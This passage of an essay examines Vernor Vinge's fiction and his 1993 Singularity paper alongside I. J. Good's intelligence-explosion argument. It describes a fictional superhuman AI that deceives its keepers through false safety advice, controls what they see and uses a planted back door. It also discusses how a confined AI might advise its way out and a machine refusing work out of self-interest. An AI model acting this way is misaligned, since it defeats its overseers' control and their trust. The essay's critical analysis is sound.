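- Aliens invaded and wiped people out.
- People ruined the environment and died with it.
- They killed one another in a nuclear war.
- They became so much more intelligent that they turned into something else, and left the Earth or stopped being recognisable as people.

All four explanations would account for an empty planet, and after so long there are no ruins left to examine. The characters reject the first three in turn. Vinge has them reject nuclear war because he thinks people are too resourceful for one war to wipe them out. This is a judgement about human nature, and a character with a lower opinion of people could reasonably disagree.

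Events in the years just before the disappearance support the fourth explanation. Ramshackle Vampire describes a slightly superhuman group that, early in the twenty-third century, works out how to distil antimatter directly from the sun. Two years later, another, slightly more intelligent group finds such projects boring. If progress was already that fast and people's aims were changing with it, the trend would soon have produced beings whose plans the survivors couldn't follow. Here Vinge depicts the runaway, which he had left out of the *Omni* passage. The date is later than one would expect from the essay because, in these novels, the authority in *The Peace War* had held technology back.

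The survivors in the novel never get proof of what happened. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the Singularity as "implied" and groups the novel with other stories whose main characters were left behind by a great change. Such characters can report what the world was like before the change and what was missing afterwards, which is all Vinge thought a human author could honestly describe.

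Many readers met the idea in this novel and not in *Omni*. One of them, the programmer Hal Finney, pointed out in a 1998 mailing-list debate about the Singularity that the event in the novel doesn't seem to involve advanced AI at all (*Re: Singularity*, 1998). Judging by the character who had lived closest to it, technology had given people something like telepathy, and their minds had merged into a group mind. On that account, people had disappeared by amplifying their own minds, without an ultraintelligent machine. But the character had gone into stasis before the end, so he was also guessing.

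## A Fire Upon the Deep: limiting intelligence so that a story can be told

Vinge set a murder mystery on an empty planet by sending his characters past the Singularity in stasis. He could not write about an interstellar empire that way, because he expected superhuman minds to be making the decisions long before anyone settled the galaxy, and neither an author nor a reader could follow their reasoning. In 1993 he wrote that hard science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

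Over the years he named several ways round it:

- A huge disaster throws technology back, like the nuclear war in his *Omni* essay. He told Blaschke that the mixture of old and new technology this leaves behind is something a writer can describe.
- Superhuman minds exist, but something holds them offstage or limits what they can do.
- The Singularity has happened and nobody has noticed. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Vinge called this "Invisible Singularity" a useful tool for writers, though he expected the real one to be strikingly evident.
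- Progress levels off by itself before anyone builds a superhuman mind.
- The laws of physics rule out superhuman minds in some parts of the universe.

A few writers avoid all of these and write about characters who are outgrowing human understanding. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, his notes for a lecture to computer specialists, Vinge (2005) called this "nearly impossible" and named Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as one of the most interesting attempts.

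In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge limits intelligence with a law of physics, which avoids the drawbacks of two other devices. A disaster only delays the problem, because the survivors will rebuild and face it again a few centuries later. If superhuman minds exist but stay out of the story, the writer has to guess what reason a superhuman would have for staying out.

### The four Zones

In the novel the laws of nature change with distance from the centre of the galaxy. The further out a mind or machine is, the better it can work. The characters divide the galaxy into four Zones of Thought, from the centre outwards:

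| Zone | Living minds | Machines and travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Only the most rudimentary intelligence | A ship that strays in is stuck, because its crew can no longer think well enough to fly it |
| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | Human-level intelligence | No true artificial intelligence, and nothing travels faster than light |
| Beyond | Human-level intelligence, in a vast number of species | Machines can match people, and ships and messages can outrun light |
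| Transcend | Superhuman "Powers" | Superhuman machines |

The change is gradual within a Zone, and it affects machines more than brains. A ship from the upper Beyond works less and less well as it descends.

The Zones limit where Good's intelligence explosion can happen. In the Beyond, a machine as clever as a person could design a cleverer one, but the new machine wouldn't work there, so the improvements can continue only in the Transcend. Civilisations that reach this point move there and take their superhuman minds with them. The species that remain in the Beyond can run starships, but a human author can still write about them.

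The Powers could still interfere from above. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024) quotes one character's explanation of why they mostly don't. He compares the lower Zones to a deep ocean and the Powers to beings on its surface, who fish in it and sometimes poison the upper levels but "can't effectively reach us". Some devices that can only be made at the top, in nearly conscious factories, still work lower down, so Vinge's characters can own technology that they could never have invented.

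In an introduction to the novel, the critic John Clute (2020) traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954). In Anderson's story, the solar system drifts out of a region of space that has always hampered brains, and everyone on Earth becomes cleverer. Anderson used the region for a single event, whereas Vinge's characters can travel between regions in both directions. Vinge told io9, in the interview *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be “very obvious”*, that the Zones turn the Singularity into something spatial rather than temporal.

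### "The Blabber"

Vinge first used the Zones in a novella, "The Blabber". He says in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* (1993) that he wrote it over the Christmas break of 1987–88, when he had worked out most of the novel's background but not its details. The novella appeared in 1988 and is a sequel to the novel, which he hadn't yet written.

The story takes place just inside the Slow Zone, on a colony whose human settlers came from the Great Lakes region of North America. Traders arrive from the Beyond with advanced technology to exchange for human cultural artefacts. In *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again*, Alan Brown (2017) found a joy in the story that he hadn't seen in Vinge's earlier work. He credited the Zones, which freed Vinge from rigid extrapolation but still gave him consistent rules.

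The device also lets Vinge make the visitors in "The Blabber" shrewd merchants. He thought that in the real future, visitors with technology that far ahead of ours would probably be superhuman, which would leave an author little to write about.

### The experiment at the High Lab

The novel opens in the lowest part of the Transcend, just outside the Beyond. Researchers from a human civilisation, Straumli Realm, have found an archive that disappeared from the galactic networks perhaps five billion years ago. They have brought their families and set up a school. They plan to stay one to five years, learn a secret or two that will make the Realm rich, and then sell the location.

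They joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb, but they also take precautions. They use their own computers, which they know are clean, and they are wary of connecting the site to a network because a Power might seize what they have found. The archive seems to be only a library, with no working machinery, so they think "it should be safe" (Vinge, 1992).

But the researchers follow recipes in the library to build a local network faster than anything at home, and they add to it as further recipes direct. The network becomes superhuman "almost without the humans realizing". By then the clean computers are just front ends to the devices built from the recipes. An ancient Power, which the rest of the galaxy will call the Blight, wakes in the network. It controls every camera and every message from home, so the researchers see only what it wants them to see.

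Some of the researchers become suspicious anyway. They pretend to prepare for an ordinary departure, put the children into suspended animation and load them onto a cargo ship. Two programs that began as copies of two researchers are also plotting against the Blight from inside the network. The Blight finds the escape amusing until it checks an old inventory and learns that the armed frigate is carrying a data container from the archive.

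The Blight has no weapon that can hurt the frigate at that range, only a communications laser. It shines the laser on a sensor whose warnings the frigate's computer cannot ignore, and gets in through a back door it planted earlier. The frigate explodes. The Blight hardly notices the cargo ship jump away, although that ship carries the real means of defeating it. The children's father says "We made a monster, and ran" in the first chapter, as the family prepares to land on an unknown planet.

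The researchers at the High Lab take safety advice from the archive, much as Good hoped people would from the first ultraintelligent machine. The archive recommended keeping supply ships away as a precaution, and none has called for six months, but this isolation turns out to be part of the trap. Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it carries the same risk, since its advice could also be a trap.

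The comparison isn't quite fair to Good. The designers of his machine could at least try to make it serve people, whereas the researchers in the novel revive somebody else's machine, whose aims are billions of years old. The Blight's growth also isn't a clear case of an intelligence explosion. The Blight changes more in ten seconds than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years, but it is using stored instructions to recover abilities it had before. If machines ever designed better machines in the way Good described, they did it long before the novel begins.

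The scene is closer to Vinge's own 1993 argument. In his symposium paper, Vinge discussed the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and rejected it, partly because a confined mind could give its keepers advice that would set it free. Vinge's working notes on the opening are dated January to June 1991, so he was revising a story about cautious people and bad advice about two years before the symposium.

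He also changed their motive. In the earliest draft, as Vinge recalled, Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. In the published version, its people act in the hope of profit. This made Vinge uneasy for a different reason, and he wrote in a note that he didn't want to disparage the pursuit of wealth. But the profit motive makes the experiment more ordinary, and it fits the claim in his 1993 paper that economic advantage would tempt people to build such machines as surely as military advantage would.

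The story isn't evidence that confinement fails, because Vinge decided what was in the archive and could have given the same researchers, with the same precautions, a harmless library. But a story can still expose a flaw in a plan. The researchers assume that stored information can't act, which is true only until someone carries out its instructions. They also assume they would notice if something went wrong, although their cameras run on the suspect network. Both mistakes would be possible under ordinary physics. A novelist can only guess how often a real machine would be hostile, or clever enough to exploit them.

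The ending depends much more on the invented physics. A Power called Old One, which the Blight kills, passes what it knows to a man named Pham Nuwen, who uses it to set off the device from the cargo ship. The device pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years. The Blight can't exist in the Slow Zone and dies, but thousands of civilisations also collapse, and trillions of people die. Even in fiction, people defeat the Blight only with help from another superhuman mind and a change in the laws of nature, and nobody in the real world could plan on either.

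### A future of failed dreams

Vinge didn't believe in the Zones. He told Raymond McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". He told io9 that they rested on a magical assumption and that "in reality we're all in the Slow Zone". Taken literally, that last remark would mean that nobody can ever build a superhuman machine, which he certainly didn't think. He probably meant that nothing travels faster than light anywhere.

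Vinge valued the control the Zones gave him. He described them to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress". By moving a story inwards or outwards, he could choose how clever its minds and machines were allowed to be.

The Slow Zone let Vinge imagine a future in which the Singularity never comes. He described that future in 1998, in his replies to the comments that Hanson had collected. If people fail to create superhuman intelligence, they will still find "lots of neat things" to do, but their technology will stop improving after a few hundred years, and they will then look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

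Vinge suggested a possible cause, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that computer hardware improves exponentially. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. To double what the software can do, engineers would have to square the power of the hardware, so a computer a million times as powerful as some early model would have to become a million million times as powerful as that model. Vinge stressed that he wasn't proposing this as a true principle and admitted he had no measure of what software achieves.

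*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a prequel set in the Slow Zone, shows people thousands of years after that levelling-off. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* describes a trading people called the Qeng Ho, whose archives hold enough old programs to solve almost any problem, though finding the right one is a full-time job. The characters have never heard of the Zones, and *A Finite Future* (2011), a review, notes that to them the Slow Zone is simply the universe. Pham Nuwen dreams that there may be something more towards the galactic core, which is exactly the wrong direction.

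The prequel's characters can't tell whether they have failed to build thinking machines because the problem is too hard or because they live in the wrong part of the galaxy. Readers know that location is the reason, but only because Vinge invented an explanation that doesn't apply to the real world. The prequel therefore portrays life after progress has stopped convincingly, but Vinge's explanation gives no reason to think that real progress will stop.

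### Powers that a reader can understand

In 1998 Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping clever people from thinking about the future, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that he had made the Zones as a "playing field" for trying out different possibilities. He suggested that one such possibility is that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for a force of nature. He gave the Zones as an example, since the novel's characters don't know whether the Zones are natural or somebody made them.

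Such an intelligence would fit the unknowability claim well, since nobody in the story has any idea what it wants. The Powers who take part in the plot are easier to understand. In the interview with io9, Vinge recalled one that explains to the humans why it won't help them against the Blight. It compares itself to a homeowner who doesn't want to get into a shooting match with a neighbour who is poisoning the plants.

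The Blight is hardly more mysterious. Vinge begins the novel by asking how to describe such a thing, and warns that "even the omniscient viewpoint quails". A few pages later he describes its feelings. He hesitates over the word "emotions", then lists elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief, each for a reason that would make sense in a person who had nearly been killed. He knew this was a problem. In his note on the passage, he wrote, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV [point of view] -- too bad!"

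One defence of Vinge is that readers meet only unusual Powers. He told io9 that the Blight was "a bottom feeder", one of the few Powers that try to make a living at the edge of the Transcend. Most of the others lose interest in the lower Zones and never appear, and they may be as incomprehensible as he claimed. But then his claim wouldn't fully apply to every superhuman mind. If some want to survive, avoid trouble or take over their neighbours, people can understand something about them in advance, even if they can't predict their methods.

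In 1998 Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but a more "level-headed" view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years, a period that includes much of his work on the novel. He now thought a superhuman might be a good deal like a person with extraordinary intuition. Its conscious part might be no deeper than ours, while the rest of it handled vast amounts of information unconsciously. The novel's opening hints at this view. The network at the High Lab is already more than human but mostly not self-aware, and the narrator remarks that self-awareness is "much over-rated".

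## Vinge in 1993: the end of the human era

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented laws of nature that kept superhuman minds at the edge of the galaxy. In 1993, he told a meeting of engineers what he expected to happen in the real world.

### A novelist at a NASA symposium

NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held the meeting, VISION-21, on 30 and 31 March 1993. A volunteer group at Lewis ran it because its members wanted somewhere to discuss technologies that didn't exist yet. The call for papers, Schilling's *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* (1992), had gone out the previous November on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. According to the catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the meeting was meant to stimulate thinking about the sciences and technologies needed to explore space over the next thousand years.

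According to the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted to mix disciplines, so they invited four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields. Hans Moravec built robots and had proposed using long tethers for transport in orbit. Carol Stoker worked on remotely operated robots and studied Mars. Myron Krueger worked on both the art and the science of virtual reality. Vinge was both an academic and a novelist. The participants met at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, where Vinge also took part in a workshop.

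Vinge's paper is the first of the invited papers in NASA Conference Publication 10129, on pages 11 to 22. The other contributions include a simulator for rocket engines and a plan to survey and colonise the Milky Way. Among these, Vinge's timescale was more unusual than his subject. The organisers were thinking about the next thousand years, and Vinge admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing the events he predicted from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

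### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge argued that the world was on the edge of a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". The cause would be the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, and he saw four ways in which this could happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman mind.
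- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as another reason for confidence. This is reasonable if the routes can fail separately, and in one respect they can. If nobody ever works out how to program a mind, a person with a very good computer link could still become superhuman, since the person already has a mind. But the first three routes all need better hardware, and Vinge conceded in notes he added in 2003, printed in a later edition of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), that the biological route indirectly depends on it too. A halt in hardware progress would therefore threaten all four routes at once.

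Vinge therefore relied heavily on the trend in hardware, which had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. The proceedings open with a reason for caution about such curves, a chart by Marc Millis of NASA Lewis in which every technology improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, until another replaces it. Steamships replaced sailing ships in this way, and jets replaced propeller aircraft. For Vinge's argument to hold, computers had to keep improving only until they produced the first superhuman minds, which could then look for replacement technologies themselves.

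Vinge didn't think hardware would be enough. He expected the software to take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. But he had "little doubt" that people could build a more intelligent machine shortly after building one that equalled a person. He gave no reason for this, whereas Good had at least offered his guess about doubling the cost.

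Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing the change with the earlier one from animals to humans. Animal species mostly solve problems through natural selection, which tests variations on real animals, and the failures die. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads and reject a bad idea without dying of it. Vinge estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A superhuman mind would run such simulations much faster still, and one problem it could work on is how to create an even more intelligent mind.

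The comparison is good because it gives a mechanism for the speed-up and a case where something like it has already happened. But people can try out an idea in their heads only if they know roughly how the world will respond, and they learned much of that from slow experiments. An engineer can reject a bridge design on paper because other engineers tested steel. A faster mind would finish the work on paper quickly but might then have to wait for the tests.

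### What Vinge cut from Good

At this point Vinge brings in Good, as someone who recognised some of the implications in the 1960s. He quotes about 120 words from two places in the 1965 paper, 45 pages apart. He takes Good's three-sentence argument from the beginning and the forecast for the twentieth century from the conclusions. He keeps the docility clause, so his readers got the condition that History of Information leaves out. He also made several cuts, which are easy to see beside the full text of Good's paper:

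| What Vinge left out | Where Good put it | How Vinge marked the cut in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| References to three earlier works | After the words "far behind" | No mark |
| Two sentences saying that the point is rarely made outside science fiction, which is sometimes worth taking seriously | Straight after the docility clause | Dots between the two passages |
| "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'" | End of the forecast sentence | A full stop, as if Good's sentence ended there |
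| The prediction that this will transform society "in an unimaginable way" | Straight after the forecast | No mark |

These cuts don't change Good's argument, but two of them leave out remarks that would have supported Vinge's own points. In his next paragraph, Vinge says that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the concrete impact of the idea. Good had made a similar remark 28 years earlier, in a passage Vinge cut. Vinge also ended the quotation just before the sentence in which Good used the word "unimaginable", the closest Good came to Vinge's claim of unknowability.

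The missing references matter more, because without them the passage looks like a single flash of insight. All three are to Good's own work: a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, the 1959 IBM lecture on perceptrons, and the 1962 chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence. The Hartree review suggests that Good had touched on the subject as early as 1951. Vinge goes on to criticise Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequences, but a reader who followed up the reference to the 1959 lecture would have found Good saying that the explosion might end in "the extermination of the human race".

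The version with the 2003 notes partly repairs this. It replaces the references with dots and a bracketed comment that Good "cites three of his earlier papers", but the forecast still ends with a full stop in the wrong place. In one of the notes, Vinge says that he took "a close look" at Good's paper while preparing them and found it even more insightful than the quotation showed. This suggests that he hadn't looked closely in 1993, and not knowing the rest of the paper would explain the cuts better than a wish to make Good seem naive.

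### From the last invention to the end of the human era

Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought people could no more use Good's machine as a "tool" than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

The criticism is fair to the 1965 paper, but only because of the word "pursue", since Good does mention a bad outcome there. To estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, he started from an economist's guess that J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", since it would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, since there was "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become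 redundant". He then went straight on to ask whether a machine could feel pain.

Good also came close to Vinge's objection without noticing its importance. Just after the docility clause, he mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. A machine that disobeys out of self-interest is not docile. But Good treats the refusal only as a possible obstacle to the explosion, answering that the machine could gradually improve itself instead, and doesn't ask what else it might refuse to do.

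Vinge's conclusion requires him to assume, as Good did not, that a mind far more intelligent than its makers will not remain in their service. His only support for this at this point is the comparison with rabbits, but rabbits didn't make people. Human wants evolved without any pressure to serve rabbits, whereas the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would at least try to decide what it wanted. Parents and babies are a closer comparison. Parents are far more intelligent than their babies but still get up in the night for them, because natural selection gave parents that motive. A large gap in intelligence therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the more intelligent mind will serve the other.

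Vinge could answer that a parent isn't a baby's tool either. The baby can't dismiss the parent or overrule or judge the parent's decisions, and depends entirely on the parent's goodwill. People also look after their cats, but they decide how, and often have them neutered. Vinge's claim is much stronger if it means that nobody can control a far more intelligent being the way they control a hammer, even if that being is kind. This is a real objection to Good, who hoped that people could turn the machine's docility into lasting control. But it shows only that people would be at the machine's mercy, not what the machine would do.

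In his abstract, Vinge predicts that the human era will end shortly after people get the means to create superhuman intelligence, but he does not predict that people will die. If the human era is the period in which people make the discoveries and decide where history goes, Good's argument nearly implies that it will end. An ultraintelligent machine that is the last invention people need to make will do the inventing from then on, however docile it is. People could still choose among its inventions, but they would have to rely on it to explain the choices. If the end of the human era means that people lose all say over what happens to them, Vinge also needs his premise that such a machine would not be humanity's tool.

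Elsewhere in the paper, Vinge imagines a machine that does serve people, a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that satisfies every safe wish and still has 99.9 per cent of its time free. He calls this a wonderful dream. He objects that competitors would prefer machines without such strict rules, but he never says that such a servant is impossible. His claim that the machine won't be a tool therefore depends partly on his argument about competition.

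### Whether anyone could prevent it

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. As an example of such a ban, he cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people have outlawed machines that imitate the human mind.

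This argument fits badly with the claim that the machine won't be a tool. A country races to build a weapon because it expects to control it. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, the winner gains no advantage and may be the first to suffer. Any government that understood this would have a reason to want a ban that bound everyone, including itself.

The argument works better if it is about the steps before the superhuman machine, and Vinge did write about "every advance in automation". Those earlier machines are still profitable tools, but nobody knows which of them will be the last. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, and he imagined them protesting that all the previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Each competitor can therefore have a good reason to build the next machine, even though none of them wants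 to build the superhuman one.

This makes prevention difficult, but Vinge claimed it was impossible, and to support that he would have to show that countries could never stop together. A joint ban depends on whether each country can detect cheating by the others, which would be hard if the work needed only ordinary computers and easier if it needed rare and enormous ones. Vinge doesn't discuss this problem. Good came to share his pessimism, since in his 1998 biography he also blamed competition between countries.

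Vinge thought people might still be able to influence the change. He compared them to someone at the top of a slope, where a small push can start even the largest avalanche and may affect where it goes. He admitted that the right push might not be clear. In 2003 he added that planning would be much easier if the change took decades rather than a few hundred hours. The worst case he could think of was two countries racing each other with secret projects. Decades' worth of espionage might then fit into the last few hours, and people might hand over all judgement to machines with very destructive goals.

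### The signs that it isn't coming

Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if he was wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought involves something no computation can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle had argued that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them. Vinge wrote that if either argument was valid, there might never be a Singularity.

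Vinge gave Searle's objection too much weight. Searle argued that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding anything. Such a machine could still meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence and set off his intelligence explosion, even if it weren't conscious. The objection has more force against Vinge's own description of the first route to superhuman intelligence, which requires the computer to be "awake".

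The doubt Vinge took most seriously in 1993 was about how much computing power the brain has. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of the participants believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak.

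That shortfall alone would only cause a delay. A factor of ten thousand million is about 33 doublings, so computers that doubled in power every two years would make it up in about 66 years. Vinge therefore needed a reason for the doubling to stop. He supposed that each new generation of hardware is harder to design than the last, and that engineers can keep up only by automating more of the design work. If machines never became clever enough to take over that work, computing power would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

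The result would be very powerful computers that never woke up. Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, but that it would also be "an end of progress". He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted such an end. Stent had also written that greater-than-human intelligence, the development Vinge was forecasting, would be enough to upset his prediction.

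By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the best argument against his own position, which was that people might get all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind, because large programs become too complex for anyone to manage. He recommended watching how well engineers coped with very large software projects and whether they could apply methods from biology to huge networks of processors.

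Vinge expected other signs if the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. New ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, his odd ideas could take decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

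These symptoms are much weaker evidence than a halt in hardware progress would be. Ordinary automation can put people out of work, and a fashion for science fiction can spread ideas quickly, even if no superhuman mind ever follows. The levelling-off was the better test because Vinge gave it a date and it could have counted against his prediction.

### How bad it could be

Vinge thought that if people couldn't prevent the Singularity, confine the machines or bind them with rules, the result could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he thought there might be a more frightening one. He asked his audience to think of the different ways people treat animals, and then to imagine what uses a world of superhuman minds would have for something about as clever as a person.

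There would be plenty of such uses. A human-level mind could run a piece of equipment or work as one component of a much larger mind. Vinge was drawing on Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simpler parts, and he thought some parts of a superhuman mind might be very competent. Some of these human-level minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a one-sided dedication to their task that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". None would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to a human being.

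Vinge doesn't explain why this would be worse than extinction. The most likely reason is that a dead species has no experiences, while these minds might have bad ones or might have lost the ability to care what happens to them. The second case is more disturbing because the creature would never complain. Good had asked in his 1965 paper whether a machine could feel pain and whether it was right to dismantle an obsolete one, so he had noticed that machines might be victims, and Vinge added that the victims might be our closest successors.

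### Amplifying people instead

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, the idea he had started with in "Bookworm, Run!", would be a safer approach. He thought it was probably an easier way to superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human being. He also thought it was well under way, mostly without its developers noticing. In his view, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

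Vinge suggested a long list of projects for ordinary computer science departments. Programmers could build displays that let a person's intuition guide a machine through problems usually left to the machine. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. Software for meetings could separate members' expertise from their egos, so that a group worked better than any of its members. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

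Vinge also proposed connecting computers to the nervous system. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes with great precision. This might be easier if the electrodes were present while the brain was forming, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, which might in the long run produce animals with "interesting intellectual abilities". His first story about amplification had featured such an animal, a chimpanzee named Norman.

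Good had already written in 1965 that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, perhaps the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in a very close relationship. He recommended programs that would let a chess player and a computer work together, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He also proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes it useless to memorise openings. Vinge noticed these ideas when he reread the paper for his 2003 notes. Good saw the partnership as a temporary stage whose successes by about 1980 might persuade people to pay for an ultraintelligent machine, whereas Vinge thought it could lead to a superhuman mind on its own.

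But Vinge couldn't show that amplifying human intelligence was safer. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and an amplified human would keep the instincts it produced. A mind designed from scratch might be "a much more benign entity" than one that began with "fang and talon". If the internet and all its users together became a superhuman mind, the result would at least be egalitarian, but he knew that it could also seem a nightmare. He was sure only that people should consider these projects, since they might offer more options.

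In "True Names", Pollack is thankful that the growing mind on the network began as a woman he knows and not as a program. By 1993 Vinge no longer thought that a human origin was much of a guarantee. His argument also weakens his earlier comparison with rabbits. If engineers could build a mind kinder than a person, the way people treat less intelligent animals is a poor guide to how such a mind would treat people.

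Vinge also considered the best case, in which people become their own successors, those who prefer to remain unchanged are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. He still found it alarming. A mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a loop of tape. Anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would therefore have to keep growing, and might eventually feel little kinship with their original self. Superhuman minds would probably also exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and might copy or merge parts of themselves, making it hard to say where one person stopped and another began.

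Vinge concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought assumes separate minds with slow connections between them. This goes too far, because a mind that merges with others can still be in pain, and a powerful mind can still decide whether to hurt a weak one that hasn't merged. A few pages earlier, Vinge himself had said, without needing a new ethics, that the outcome might be pretty bad.

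### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge thought some ethical ideas might survive the change, and he came back to Good's "Meta-Golden Rule," which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

The ordinary golden rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. It works best between equals, who can imagine being in each other's place and can often return a favour or an injury. Good's version involves three parties. It tells people to treat a far less powerful being, such as an animal, as they would want a far more powerful being to treat them. A superhuman mind that followed the rule would treat people as it would want a still greater mind to treat it.

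Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and reported that most of his friends didn't believe it, because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its terms, the difficulty is that no one in the chain is rewarded for sparing those below them. Rabbits can't reward people, people would have little to offer a superhuman mind, and the being at the top has no superior to fear.

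One partial answer, which Vinge doesn't give, is that even a very powerful mind may be unsure that it is at the top or will stay there. In Good's explosion every machine except the last becomes inferior to a later one, so nearly all of them would be better off if everyone kept the rule. But that alone doesn't give any one machine a reason to keep it, because its kindness to those below doesn't make its successor kind. To have such a reason, it would need some influence over its successor, perhaps through designing it, or some grounds to think that the successor will reason as it did.

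Vinge used the rule more modestly, saying that if people were able to follow it, that "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". Humans are the only available example of minds with great power over weaker ones. If they can be kind to creatures that can't repay them, another intelligent species might be too. By the same reasoning, how people actually treat animals is discouraging evidence, and Vinge had already used it to suggest how bad things might get.

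Vinge couldn't say where Good had proposed the rule. In the paper's list of sources, he asks for help finding it and says he clearly remembers hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. People on the internet had pointed him to something similar, the "metalaw" of the American lawyer Andrew Haley. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012) dates the term to 1956 and defines it as a system of laws for relations between all intelligent species. Haley thought the golden rule might fail with beings of a different kind, who might not like what people like. According to Time, he told a congress on space travel in Rome, "We must treat them as they desire to be treated."

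Haley's rule is for beings who differ in what they want, even if they are equally powerful, whereas Good's is for beings who differ in power and has the stronger one consider how it would want its own superiors to treat it. Good also wrote about superior beings in "The Human Preserve", an article listed in the references of his 1965 paper. In it, powerful entities keep order in the galaxy and leave humanity undisturbed. The rule would fit well there, and the article may be what Vinge was remembering, but that is only a guess.

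In the symposium paper, Vinge first criticizes Good for stopping short of the disturbing consequences, and later credits him with the rule, one of the paper's few hopeful ideas. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the shortened version published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, keeps the criticism but drops the rule. The reprint with the 2003 notes restores the rule, with a remark that Vinge still couldn't find the reference.

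## Was Good's paper forgotten between 1965 and 1993?

Good's argument may never have been forgotten. It took up only three sentences of a long paper that was mostly about the brain, but popular writers such as Arthur C. Clarke later passed the idea on to far more people than ever read *Advances in Computers*, where the paper appeared. When Vinge quoted Good in Ohio in 1993, 28 years after the paper was published, he didn't present the argument as lost. Straight after the quotation, he wrote that recognition of what was coming had spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s.

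Both views could be right, because people can stop reading a paper and still use its phrases. Most people who talk about the "survival of the fittest" have never read the Herbert Spencer book it comes from. People can also pass on an idea without using the original phrase or the author's name, or come up with the idea independently.

### Who read the paper, and what for

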